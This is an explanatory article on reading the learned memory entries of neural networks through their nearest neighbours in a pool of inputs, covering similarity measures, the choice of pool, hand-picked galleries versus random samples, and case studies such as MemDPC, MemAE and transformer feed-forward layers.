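# Reading Learned Memory Entries in Neural Networks Through Their Nearest Neighbours

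## What learned memory entries are and how their nearest neighbours are found

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. In some networks, part of the parameters forms a bank, which is a list of vectors that the network compares with its inputs or combines into its output. Each vector in the bank is a memory entry. Training, not a researcher, sets the numbers in each entry, changing them slightly at each step in the direction that lowers the network's error. The result might be a thousand entries of 256 numbers each, with no labels to show what any entry is for.

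Researchers usually infer what an entry represents by searching a collection of images, videos or texts for the items whose internal representations lie closest to it, then looking for what those items have in common. If the ten closest photographs all show brick walls, the entry probably has something to do with brick walls, repeating rectangles or the colour red.

### Encoders and feature vectors

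An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a feature vector, the list of numbers that represents the input at a given layer. For example, a photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer multiplies, adds and thresholds the numbers it receives, and a middle layer might output 256 numbers for the photograph. Every input is then a point in a 256-dimensional space, so we can find which inputs lie near each other.

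Training determines which vectors end up near each other. Google's *Candidate generation overview*, teaching material on recommender systems, gives the example of YouTube videos that the same person usually watches, whose vectors end up close together. Such videos need not look alike. A network trained to name objects will to some extent place objects of the same kind near each other, while one trained to predict the next moment of a video may group by texture or motion instead. An entry's neighbours may therefore not share what a person would notice first, because the training task may never have rewarded it.

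A memory entry is a point in the same space as the network's feature vectors if it has the same number of coordinates and the network compares or mixes it with them. The entry can therefore have neighbours among the inputs, even though it is not the representation of any input.

### Why the numbers themselves are unreadable

An entry's coordinates don't in general measure properties such as redness, so reading its numbers directly doesn't show what it represents. For example, multiplying the entry (2, 1) by an input's feature vector (4, 2.1) coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 2.1 = 10.1. Rotating the whole space by ninety degrees turns the entry into (−1, 2) and the input into (−2.1, 4), and the sum is still 2.1 + 8 = 10.1. The entry's first coordinate has changed from 2 to −1, but a network that relies only on such sums behaves identically with either set of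 numbers.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, note that for a family of linear recommender models, rotating both sets of learned vectors in the same way leaves the predictions unchanged. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how transformers (the design behind current language models) work, makes a similar argument about the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. Every layer reads and writes through its own linear maps, which can absorb any change of coordinates. The version a given network ends up with, out of all the equivalent ones, seems to be an accident of training. *Features of SAEs are universal* compares the internal coordinates of separately trained models and finds that the rotation between them is almost exactly as far from no rotation as a random one would be.

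Contrary to the theory, some coordinates in real transformers stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. This would explain why those coordinates are special, but not what each one means.

Rotating the space changes an entry's coordinates but not its distance or angle to each input, so its nearest neighbours stay the same. This is the main technical reason for reading an entry through its neighbours.

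### The main forms of learned memory

The simplest form is a slot memory, in which the network's prediction is a weighted average of the entries. Each entry's weight, called its addressing weight, is how strongly the network uses that entry for a given input. *Memory-augmented Dense Predictive Coding for Video Representation Learning* (Han, Xie and Zisserman, 2020) describes a video network, MemDPC, with 1,024 slots.

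Each entry in a key-value memory consists of a key, the vector that the network matches against the input, and a value, the vector that it adds to the output when the key matches. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) sets out the standard version. The network turns the input into a query vector q and scores every key by s_i = q · k_i. It keeps the few highest scores and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. The output is the sum of the corresponding values, each multiplied by its rescaled score. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, built such layers into language models with up to 64 million keys. Comparing a query with every key for every word would take too much computation, so they assembled each key from two halves, drawn from two much shorter lists. About a thousand half-keys in each list yield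 about a million whole keys. Each of these keys shares one of its halves with roughly two thousand others, so their nearest neighbours will tend to overlap.

The feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer can also be read as key-value memories, though they weren't designed as such. These layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters and compute f(x · Kᵀ) · V, where x is the input, K and V are parameter matrices, and f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this is almost the formula of a key-value memory, with the rows of K as keys and the rows of V as values. The only difference is that a key-value memory uses a softmax in place of f. The 16-layer language model they studied has 4,096 key-value pairs per layer, 65,536 in all.

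A prototype is a memory entry whose similarity to the input is used directly in the network's decision. Some networks learn their prototypes and then tie them to real examples. The image classifier ProtoPNet, for instance, periodically replaces each learned vector with the feature vector of the closest patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection. Other networks take their prototypes from real cases. In *HAMLET*, Deiss, Biswal and colleagues (2018) classified brain recordings from intensive care using 512 reference vectors. They chose these by clustering the recordings of each class separately, and noted which recording each vector came from, so anyone interpreting a vector can look up its recording instead of searching for its meaning.

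A network with a codebook replaces a feature vector with one or a few codes from a fixed list, so each code is either active or inactive. *Codebook Features* (2023) applies this to language models and forms hypotheses about each code from the examples that activate it.

The largest banks now in use work differently. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a table whose rows the model fetches according to the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text. A hash function uses a fixed rule to turn these tokens into row numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, reports 196 billion parameters in these tables, with about 16 million rows in each. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar component. The rows are learned vectors like any others, but their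 resemblance to an input may have nothing to do with how they are used.

### The retrieval procedure

Reading an entry takes seven steps:

1. Choose the entry. In a key-value memory, also choose between the key and the value.
2. Choose the layer whose feature vectors will meet the entry. It should be the layer where the network itself brings the two together.
3. Choose the retrieval pool, the set of inputs to search, and decide what counts as one item: a whole image or a patch, a sentence or a single word in its context.
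4. Choose a similarity measure, and a number k of items to keep.
5. Run every item in the pool through the encoder and score its feature vector against the entry.
6. Sort by score. The top k items are the entry's nearest neighbours.
7. Look at them and name what they share, or record that they share nothing.

Geva and colleagues followed this pattern with text, using sentence prefixes as their items. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, yields "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For a given key, they computed the match with every prefix in WikiText-103, the Wikipedia articles on which the model had trained, and gave the 25 best matches to a human annotator. WikiText-103 has about a hundred million words, so 25 prefixes are roughly the top one in four million. They show only what the key responds to most strongly. A key whose top matches share a clear theme may also respond, less strongly,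 to many other things.

Once the feature vectors exist, scoring takes little compute because it amounts to one large matrix multiplication. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that this was not a bottleneck for memories of up to half a million keys. For bigger searches, the paper describes a shortcut that records which side of a few random planes each vector falls on, then compares only vectors with similar records. Google offers an open-source tool for approximate search. The shortcut can miss a true neighbour, which is more tolerable in a recommender system than in a figure with three pictures per entry.

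Kaiser and colleagues, though, search for the entries that best match a given input, as a working network does, whereas a reader starts with an entry and searches for the inputs that best match it. The two searches can give different results, because the input closest to an entry may be even closer to a dozen other entries.

### Three measures of closeness

Write m for the entry, x for an input's feature vector, and ‖x‖ for the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Three measures are in common use:

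- Dot product: m · x = m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m_d x_d. Higher means closer.
- Cosine: (m · x) / (‖m‖ ‖x‖), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Higher means closer, and 1 is the maximum.
- Euclidean distance: ‖m − x‖ = √((m₁ − x₁)² + … + (m_d − x_d)²). Lower means closer.

They can give three different nearest neighbours from a pool of three inputs. Suppose the entry is (2, 1) and the pool contains the inputs A, B and C.

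| Input | Feature vector | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 12 | 0.894 | 4.12 |
| B | (2, 1.2) | 5.2 | 0.997 | 0.2 |
| C | (4, 2.1) | 10.1 | 0.9998 | 2.28 |

The dot product ranks A first because A is long. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks C first because C points in almost exactly the entry's direction. Euclidean distance ranks B first because B is the closest point to the entry. If A shows a football match, B a kitchen and C a beach, the entry has three different nearest neighbours, each correct under its own measure.

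Long vectors can rank first by dot product for many very different entries. A, for example, ranks first for every entry with positive coordinates whose first number is more than 1.05 times its second. Google warns that in recommender systems, items that appear very often in training tend to have long vectors and can dominate the results. As a compromise, Google's *Supervised similarity* suggests raising the lengths to a power below one before multiplying them by the cosine. The entry's own length affects only the Euclidean ranking. If the entry is doubled to (4, 2), A still ranks first by dot product and C by cosine, but the nearest point by Euclidean distance changes from B to C, which is 0.1 away.

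When all vectors have length 1, the three measures produce the same order (C, B, A in the example), because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2(m · x) and the dot product equals the cosine. Kaiser and colleagues keep their queries and keys at length 1 throughout training, so the choice of measure does not affect the order of neighbours in their memory.

In a network that does not do this, cosine has a subtler problem, which is that its values can be arbitrary. Steck and colleagues showed that under one common training objective for recommender models, a researcher can stretch any coordinate of one set of vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the other set without changing any prediction. In the example, doubling the entry's first coordinate and halving that of every input changes the entry to (4, 1) and the inputs to (3, 0), (1, 1.2) and (2, 2.1). The dot products are still 12,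 5.2 and 10.1, but the cosines are now 0.970, 0.807 and 0.845, so the nearest input by cosine changes from C to A. The nearest input by Euclidean distance also changes to A. Because the model's predictions are the same for both versions, they give no reason to prefer one set of cosines over the other.

Their proof covers linear models, and the freedom to stretch disappears under a second common objective. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not prove it. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion, arguing that the problem is measuring angles that training never constrained. Fixing the vectors' length during training prevents the stretching. Scaling them to length 1 afterwards does not undo the stretching, because the angles already reflect it. Both positions support reading entries with the comparison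 the network itself uses, if it uses one, and distrusting a theme that appears under only one measure.

### Resemblance, use and effect

A list of nearest neighbours directly shows which inputs resemble an entry. Further evidence is needed to establish which inputs make the network use the entry and what the entry does to the output.

In the feed-forward layers that Geva and colleagues studied, the weight on a value is ReLU(x · k), so the inputs with the highest dot product are also those for which the network uses the entry most. This need not hold with a softmax, because an entry's weight then also depends on the other entries' scores. Suppose there are only two entries, A and B. One input scores 10 against A and 12 against B, while another scores 5 against A and 1 against B. The first input is A's nearer neighbour by dot product, but the network gives A a weight of 0.12 on that input and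 0.98 on the second. If the network keeps only the highest-scoring entry, it does not use A at all on the first input.

In newer language models, the feed-forward layers multiply the key's match by a second factor, which a separate matrix computes from the same input. A strong match can therefore have almost no effect when that factor is near zero. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) extended the key-value interpretation to two such model families, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the product of the two factors instead of the match alone.

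In other designs, the entry's content plays no part in the addressing. MemDPC computes its addressing weights from the preceding video with a small separate network that does not take the slots as input. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several slots and uses a learned gate to select among them based on context, so that "python" the language and "python" the snake can use different slots. The gate has its own parameters and does not take the slots' contents as input. A slot's nearest neighbours may still be informative in these designs, since training shapes the slots and the gate together. But the link between resemblance and use may not hold, so it has to be checked by recording the addressing weights.

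Engram selects rows by hash, so unrelated phrases can land on the same row by accident. The model joins the rows it fetches (24 at each position in each of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's two memory modules) into one long vector, then compares a transformed version of that vector with the current context to set a gate between 0 and 1. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes the gate as suppressing the fetched content when it conflicts with the context. The model can therefore fetch a row but make little use of it. To learn what a row is for, listing the phrases that hash to it and the gate value for each would be more useful than searching for inputs that resemble it.

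The third question needs a different kind of evidence, because a value vector lies on the output side of its layer. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next words, using the same matrix that turns the model's final vector into a prediction. They then measured how often the value's top word was the word that actually followed the key's best-matching training prefix. This almost never happened in the first ten of the sixteen layers, but from the eleventh layer the rate climbed to 3.5%. That is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from guessing, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related. Still, for more than 96% of entries in those layers, the value's top word is not the word that followed the best-matching prefix. The low rate in the early layers may result from the conversion, which assumes that all layers share one set of coordinates. Geva and colleagues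 call this assumption naïve.

A correct reading of one value only partly explains the output, because a typical input in that model activates hundreds of entries per layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output was not the top word of any single entry.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how much the texts that activate a feature differ from the words it promotes. The features they studied were individual feed-forward units and directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite feature vectors as sums of a few learned directions. One feature responds mainly to sentences about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Either half would be hard to guess from the other, but together they suggest trade wars and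 bidding wars. For thousands of features, the researchers had a language model write some descriptions from the texts that activate the feature most and others from the words it promotes. They then generated text with the feature turned up, and had a judge model use the description to pick that text out of three sets, the other two of which were generated by turning up different features. For one group of features in Gemma 2, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with descriptions from activating texts and 56.5% with descriptions from promoted words, where chance is a third. Descriptions from activating texts were better for predicting which new sentences would activate the feature. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

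A nearest-neighbour list can support the claim that an entry matches sentences about business. Showing that the entry makes the model produce text about business requires an experiment on the output.

### What different pools can show

An entry's nearest neighbours can only come from the pool being searched. If an entry matches coral reefs but the pool contains only street scenes, the search will still return k street scenes, because it always returns k items, however poor the match. The simplest protection is to print the scores next to the pictures, because a reader who sees only the pictures can't tell whether they match the entry closely or are just the closest items in the pool.

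Searching the training data shows which of the inputs that shaped an entry it now lies closest to. Geva and colleagues chose the training set for this reason, assuming that whatever the keys store comes from examples the model has seen. In the memory of Kaiser and colleagues, a new key is the feature vector of one training example, and its value is the correct answer. When that key later leads to a right answer, the memory averages it with the new example's vector and rescales the result to length 1. Each such update gives the new example about as much weight as all the earlier ones combined, so after ten updates the original example contributes roughly a thousandth of the key. The nearest training example is therefore probably a recent one.

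A weakness of the training pool is that the encoder has also adapted to those inputs. Neighbours may be close together because the network has memorised them, and a theme they share may only reflect near-duplicates. A test pool rules out this explanation because it contains inputs of the same kind that the network never trained on. If an entry's neighbours are brick walls in both pools, the entry matches brick walls in general, not just a particular set of training photos. Geva and colleagues switched to held-out text when they studied how entries combine while the model runs, using 4,000 random prefixes.

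Pools from outside the training data test how widely a reading holds. They are also sometimes the only option, since the companies behind many large models do not publish their training data. A negative result from an outside pool is hard to interpret, because the entry may be narrower than its label, the encoder may place unfamiliar material in odd positions, or the pool may lack the right inputs. The last of these happened with some sparse-autoencoder features that researchers had written off as "dead" because no text in the searched collection activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the words that such a feature promotes to compose new texts, and some of those texts activated it.

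What a pool contains matters as well as its source. If four fifths of the videos show people, all three nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen entry will show people about half the time by chance alone.

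## Galleries of selected entries

A gallery is a figure that shows the nearest neighbours of a few entries, usually with one row of images or texts per entry. Papers that introduce a new memory often include one as evidence that training has filled the entries with recognisable content. How well a gallery supports that claim depends on how the researchers chose the entries and whether the network uses each entry for the inputs that resemble it.

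### The video memory of MemDPC

MemDPC, the video network of Han and colleagues, learns from unlabelled video by predicting what comes next. This is difficult because the future is uncertain. A golfer who has started a swing could have the club in many positions half a second later, but each training video shows only one of them. An earlier network by the same group, DPC, predicted the future directly from the past, whereas MemDPC must build its prediction from 1,024 learned entries that all videos share.

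The network takes 40 frames, covering about four seconds, and cuts them into eight blocks of five. An encoder turns each block into a four-by-four grid of feature vectors, each with 256 numbers. A recurrent network, which reads the blocks in order and keeps a running summary, condenses the blocks seen so far into a context c. A small network φ (phi) turns c into 1,024 scores, one per entry, and a softmax turns the scores into the addressing weights:

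p = softmax(φ(c))

The predicted feature vector is the average of the entries, weighted by p. If M is the matrix with the entries m₁ to m₁₀₂₄ as its rows, then

ẑ = pM = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₁₀₂₄m₁₀₂₄

Training uses a contrastive loss. The network takes the dot product of its prediction with the actual feature vector for that position and moment, and with actual feature vectors from other positions, moments and videos. The loss is low when the dot product with the correct vector is much higher than the rest. The paper's sample code uses 16 videos, three future blocks and 16 grid positions, so each prediction has one correct match among 768 candidates.

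Han and colleagues rewrite the score to explain how the memory handles uncertainty. The dot product of the prediction with the true feature vector z equals p₁(m₁ · z) + p₂(m₂ · z) + …, which is a weighted average of the entries' dot products with z. Suppose a swing can end in two ways. Entry A has a dot product of 10 with the first ending and 0 with the second, and entry B has the reverse. Putting all the weight on A scores 10 or 0, depending on what happens, while splitting it equally scores 5 either way.

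This is some reason to expect entries to resemble kinds of video content. But the loss depends only on the weighted average, so training doesn't require any individual entry to be recognisable. Because there are 1,024 entries in a 256-dimensional space, many different sets of weights can generally produce the same average.

In an appendix, Han and colleagues used single entries to search the training videos of UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 videos of 101 human actions. Their gallery shows entries 24, 37, 213, 238 and 414, with the three nearest training videos for each. A plot next to each row shows the lengths of all 1,024 entries and highlights the chosen one. Han and colleagues conclude that the memory "may have captured" features such as repetitive textures or wide backgrounds. They do not explain in the appendix how they chose the five entries or which similarity measure they used.

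The cautious wording seems right, partly because UCF101 contains many clips cut from the same source video. Han and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper that this makes retrieval within the training set trivial. In their main retrieval experiment, they avoided the problem by using test clips to search the training clips. They mention no such precaution in the appendix for the gallery, where three clips from one source would look alike whatever the entry represented.

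### Resemblance and use in MemDPC

MemDPC's entries are in effect values without keys, because φ does not take the entries as input. The closest thing to an entry's key is the set of weights in φ's last layer that produces its score, which the gallery does not show. If an entry's neighbours show brick walls, giving it more weight pushes the prediction towards brick walls. But the network uses the entry for videos where φ predicts that brick walls will come next, and these could look quite different. For example, the camera could be turning a street corner. φ may also hardly ever give the entry any weight. To find out, one would need a second gallery, with videos ranked by the entry's addressing weight.

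Han and colleagues plot addressing weights, but not for single entries. They picked ten action classes at random and mapped the weights p at several stages of training using t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. As training went on, the network came to use different mixtures of entries for videos of different actions, although it never saw the action labels. These maps are better evidence than the gallery of how entries are used, because they show the weights themselves and the classes were chosen at random. However, they give no information about the five entries in the gallery, which may not be among those that separate one action from another.

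Another limit is that the network uses its memory only during pre-training, when it learns from unlabelled video. Han and colleagues then discard the memory and use the context c to recognise actions. A correct reading of an entry would therefore help to explain how the encoder learned, but not how the finished network classifies a video. One of their four tests, which looks for the moment when an everyday action goes wrong, seems to be an exception. Its classifier receives both the predicted and the actual feature vector for each block, and the prediction still comes from the memory.

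The memory helps the encoder learn. After further training on labelled videos, the network classified UCF101 actions with 68.2% accuracy when pre-trained with 1,024 memory entries. Accuracy was 63.6% for DPC, which has no memory, and 61.8% for a network with no pre-training, so most of the benefit of pre-training in this comparison came from the memory. With 512 entries, accuracy was 65.3%, and with 2,048 it was 68.0%.

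These figures don't measure whether people can read the entries. Han and colleagues attribute the gain to the memory and φ taking over the representation of uncertainty, which frees the encoder to capture the overall course of an action. This mechanism would work just as well if every entry were an unrecognisable blend.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that all five entries in the MemDPC gallery are coherent, meaning that people can recognise what each entry's neighbours have in common. If Han and colleagues picked them for that reason, the share of coherent entries among all 1,024 could be anywhere from 0.5% (these five) to 100%.

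The same five rows would be much stronger evidence if they were a random sample. If a share r of all entries is coherent, the chance that five random ones all are is r⁵. This falls below 5% when r is below 0.05^(1/5), which is about 0.55. Five successes out of five would therefore put the share above about 55%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Entries drawn at random, all coherent | Share of coherent entries in the bank (95% confidence) |
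|---|---|
| 1 | above 5% |
| 5 | above 55% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |

Failures are also informative if researchers report them. If four out of five random entries were coherent, a reader could conclude that the share of coherent entries is above about 34%. If researchers examined 20 random entries and published the best five, a reader who knew about the other 15 could still conclude that the share is above about 10%. A reader who didn't know about them would be back to 0.5%. Geva and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of transformer keys by drawing the keys at random before anyone labelled them.

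Han and colleagues may have chosen the five MemDPC entries by browsing the list from the start and stopping after five good rows. All five are among the first 415 or so of the 1,024 entries, which would happen only about 1% of the time in a random draw. If they did choose this way, about 1% of the rows they browsed were good. But the evidence is weak, because other methods of choosing could produce the same entry numbers, and a pattern noticed after the fact is less surprising than its probability suggests.

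Even the 0.5% figure holds only if the five rows did not arise by chance. If three in ten UCF101 videos had a wide background, three picked at random would all have one 2.7% of the time. About 28 of the 1,024 entries would then have three such neighbours by chance, more than enough to fill a gallery. The real number could be higher, because videos that lie close to the same point usually lie fairly close to each other and may look alike for that reason alone. Random-direction controls measure how often this happens by repeating the search with random vectors.

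A hand-picked gallery can show that training without labels sometimes produces coherent, readable entries, provided that the rows it shows are unlikely to be the result of luck. It can't show how common such entries are. It also can't show that the network uses them, however many rows it includes.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much difference hand-picking makes, using feature maps from an image classifier rather than memory entries. A feature map records how strongly one learned filter responds across an image. Participants saw the images that activated a feature map most and least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. They did slightly better on feature maps that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but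 the difference was too small to rule out chance, whether the examples were natural photographs or synthetic images.

This suggests that hand-picked examples can be fairly representative, at least in that classifier. But only ten people took part, and the test was easy because one of the two new images came from the top of the range and the other from the bottom. With photographs, participants were right 92% of the time overall, which left little room for hand-picked feature maps to do better. The result is also weak evidence about MemDPC, whose training does much less to make single entries recognisable.

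### Memories in anomaly detectors

Anomaly detection means flagging unusual inputs, such as a vehicle on a pavement in surveillance footage, after training only on normal ones. A common tool is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Inputs that it reconstructs badly are flagged as anomalies, but some autoencoders reconstruct anomalies well too. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu et al., 2019) introduced MemAE, which is meant to prevent this by replacing the compressed vector with a weighted average of learned entries before reconstruction. Since the entries are learned from normal data, the reconstruction of an abnormal input should look normal and therefore differ greatly from the input.

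MemAE computes its addressing weights as a softmax over the cosine similarities between the compressed vector and the entries, so an entry's nearest neighbours are good candidates for the inputs that use it. The weights start out fairly even because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, which means the softmax can give one entry at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. With the 100 entries that Gong and colleagues used for handwritten digits, no entry can get more than about 7% of the weight at this stage. The network then sets every weight below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest, so that only a few entries contribute.

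Gong and colleagues made their gallery by decoding entries instead of using a search. They trained MemAE only on images of the digit 9, picked entries at random and ran each one alone through the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that produces the output image. The resulting images are blurry and noisy, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the decoder normally receiving a mixture of several entries. They still read the images as different typical forms of a 9. This method has no retrieval pool, so the choice of pool can't distort the results, but it gives the decoder single entries, which it rarely received in training.

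If four entries were chosen at random and all succeeded, that would put the share of such entries above 47%. But producing a 9 may not count as a success, because this decoder had only learned to draw 9s and might turn an arbitrary vector into something like a 9 as well. Without a random vector for comparison, there's no way to tell how much of the 9 comes from the entry.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, dealt with the selection problem by showing all the entries in a supplement. Their model, MEMGAN, has 50 entries for each digit, and the paper itself shows eight of these decoded. They compare these images with the four from MemAE and find their own much more distinct and recognisable.

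The comparison may reflect the decoders more than the entries. MEMGAN trains its decoder on random mixtures of entries, against a second network trained to distinguish the resulting images from real ones. A decoder that has learned to make a convincing digit from any mixture will probably make one from a single entry too. Yang and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the entries end up at the corners of the region that normal data occupies. The nearest neighbours of such an entry would be extreme rather than typical examples, perhaps the most slanted 9s.

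*Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection* (Park, Noh and Ham, 2020) uses only ten entries for surveillance video, compared with 2,000 in MemAE. It presents plots rather than a gallery, although a gallery of all ten entries would fit on one page. One plot is a t-SNE map of the entries and 10,000 randomly sampled feature vectors. The vectors form a separate cluster around each entry. Another plot shows the addressing weights for ten random feature vectors, each of which relies on only a few entries.

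Random sampling guards against cherry-picking in these plots. But the plots show only that the entries differ, not what any of them represents, such as pavement or pedestrians. The clusters also arise partly from the loss itself, which pulls each feature vector towards its nearest entry and pushes it away from the second nearest.

A replication by Stephen and Menon (2021), *Re Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, then found that many of the ten entries did nothing. They retrained the model on the same three sets of surveillance video and counted how often each entry was the best match for a feature vector. Only six entries were ever the best match on Ped2, and nine on Avenue. On ShanghaiTech, the largest of the three, one entry was the best match for every feature vector. They noticed the problem because the anomaly scores for ShanghaiTech were undefined.

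A nearest-neighbour search would not have revealed that nine ShanghaiTech entries were idle, because it returns neighbours for idle entries too. A gallery of those nine entries could have looked convincing.

Stephen and Menon also tested whether the memory affected the output. The version of the model that predicts the next video frame has skip connections, which carry detail from early layers to the decoder. When they replaced the encoder's final features and all but the first skip connection with zeros, ones or random numbers, the predicted frame looked the same. They concluded that the memory had no real effect on the predicted frame. It can still influence the anomaly score, which includes the distance from each feature vector to its nearest memory entry. On Ped2 and Avenue, the frame-predicting model performed better with the memory than without it.

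Counting over a whole dataset is a more direct way to study how a network uses its entries than a gallery. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) does this for an image classifier whose memory bank holds equal numbers of entries from every class. For each test image, the paper checks whether the entry with the highest addressing weight belongs to the image's own class, and whether at least one of the top five does. Both rates were above a random baseline on all three datasets tested. The baseline matters because five random entries would include one of the right class about 41% of the time if there were ten equally common classes. High rates show that the network uses entries of the right class, but a gallery could help show what distinguishes entries within a class.

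### Memories in language models

*MemoryPrompt* (Rakotonirina and Baroni, 2024) gives the most useful report of how rarely a reading succeeds. It attaches a small recurrent network to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. After each segment of text, the recurrent network writes five memory vectors, which the language model takes as input like five extra words at the start of the next segment. Unlike the fixed learned entries of MemDPC, these vectors change with the text, but the method of reading them is almost the same. Because they lie in the same space as the model's vocabulary vectors, Rakotonirina and Baroni measured the cosine between a memory vector and the vectors of the words that the model had to remember.

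The task was to keep track of facts that change. In one example, a man's place of work changes from Ghent to Boston, back to Ghent and then to Hamburg over a series of statements. One of the five memory vectors became more similar to each city when the update arrived, and often stayed similar through unrelated statements. It did not respond to other cities that appeared in irrelevant facts. This reading is clear and follows the vector over time instead of relying on a single list of neighbours.

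Rakotonirina and Baroni then say that they typically found no more than one vector this transparent among the five for each dataset, or at most about 20%. From the figures alone, a reader could have assumed that all five were this transparent.

The model did well despite its mostly unreadable memory. On long texts with many updates, a small language model with MemoryPrompt gave the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same model reading the whole text without MemoryPrompt. The other four vectors may hold information in a form that cosine similarity to single words can't detect, or they may contribute little. Removing them one at a time would help show which is true.

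Researchers can read some memories more reliably because the network writes to them while it works. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* describes a model that stores information about the text it is reading, so researchers can trace an entry back to the words that produced it instead of guessing its contents from its neighbours. The paper's case study, a single example, hides a six-digit number in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asks the model to find it. At each step, the figure shows the eight entries that the model retrieved in each of two layers and marks those that stored the correct next token. Most did, and the model gave the right number despite some wrong entries.

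*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent gallery. Its language model, ProtoT, replaces attention, the usual mechanism for passing information between words, with 32 learned vectors per layer. Each vector controls a channel. The more closely a word's feature vector matches that vector, relative to the other 31, the more of the word's information goes into the channel. To read a vector, Yordanov and colleagues ranked texts by how strongly the network routed them into its channel. This ranking uses the addressing weights themselves, so it avoids MemDPC's first problem.

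The main gallery shows the top texts for one vector in the first layer, which Yordanov and colleagues interpret as stories set in schools. The larger version of the model has 384 such vectors, so one example is very little evidence. The researchers also had the language model GPT-5.1 examine the ten top texts for each vector. On average, the main theme appeared in about eight of the ten, and GPT-5.1 counted almost four unrelated themes among them. The top texts for a typical vector are therefore noticeably more varied than a label like "stories set in schools" suggests, although both figures were much better than those for a null-model baseline.

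They also disrupted some of the vectors to test what they do. Disrupting one they had interpreted as "female" lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, and disrupting one interpreted as partly "male" raised it by up to 17%. Disrupting a gender-neutral vector from the same layer had a negligible effect. These results show that the network uses the vectors roughly as their labels suggest, which the gallery could not show. Selection affects these numbers too, because 16.6% is the largest drop in any test sentence, while the average drop for "women" was 3.1%.

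## Random samples of entries labelled by people

If researchers draw entries at random before anyone looks at their neighbours, the share of coherent entries in the sample estimates the share in the whole bank. Geva and colleagues did this with a transformer trained on Wikipedia and found a pattern in all 160 entries they drew. Ye and colleagues did it with Gemma 2, a much later model, and their annotator found no clear pattern in 36 out of 50. Much of the gap between these results probably comes from what each study counted as a pattern.

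### Why a feed-forward layer can be read entry by entry

Apart from some added constants, a feed-forward layer computes the formula introduced earlier:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the feature vector of one word in its context, and the rows of K and V are the keys and values. Because f acts on each key's match separately, the same formula can be written as a sum over entries:

FF(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

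Suppose x is (1, 2), the keys are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the values are (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 3). The dot products of x with the keys are 4, −1 and 2. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 4 × (1, 0) + 0 × (5, 5) + 2 × (0, 3) = (4, 6). The middle entry has the largest value vector but contributes nothing, because its key has a negative dot product with x.

The rows are worth reading because of f, since any product of matrices can be written as a sum like this. Without f, the layer would multiply x by KᵀV, and infinitely many pairs of K and V have the same product. One could mix the keys together and reverse the mixing in the values, which would change the entries but not the network's output. ReLU rules out nearly all such mixing because it acts on each key's match separately. A key can still be scaled up and its value scaled down to compensate, but this doesn't change which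 inputs match the key best.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found practical evidence that these rows are sensible units. They looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets of key-value pairs, which interpretability researchers usually call neurons, were about a hundred times smaller than sets of coordinates of the layer's output. Arora and colleagues suspect that f is the reason.

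### 160 keys from a model trained on Wikipedia

Geva and colleagues drew ten keys at random from each of the model's 16 layers. For each key, one annotator, a graduate student in natural language processing, read the 25 training prefixes that matched it best. The annotator described every pattern that occurred in at least three of these prefixes, marked which prefixes showed it, and classed it as shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

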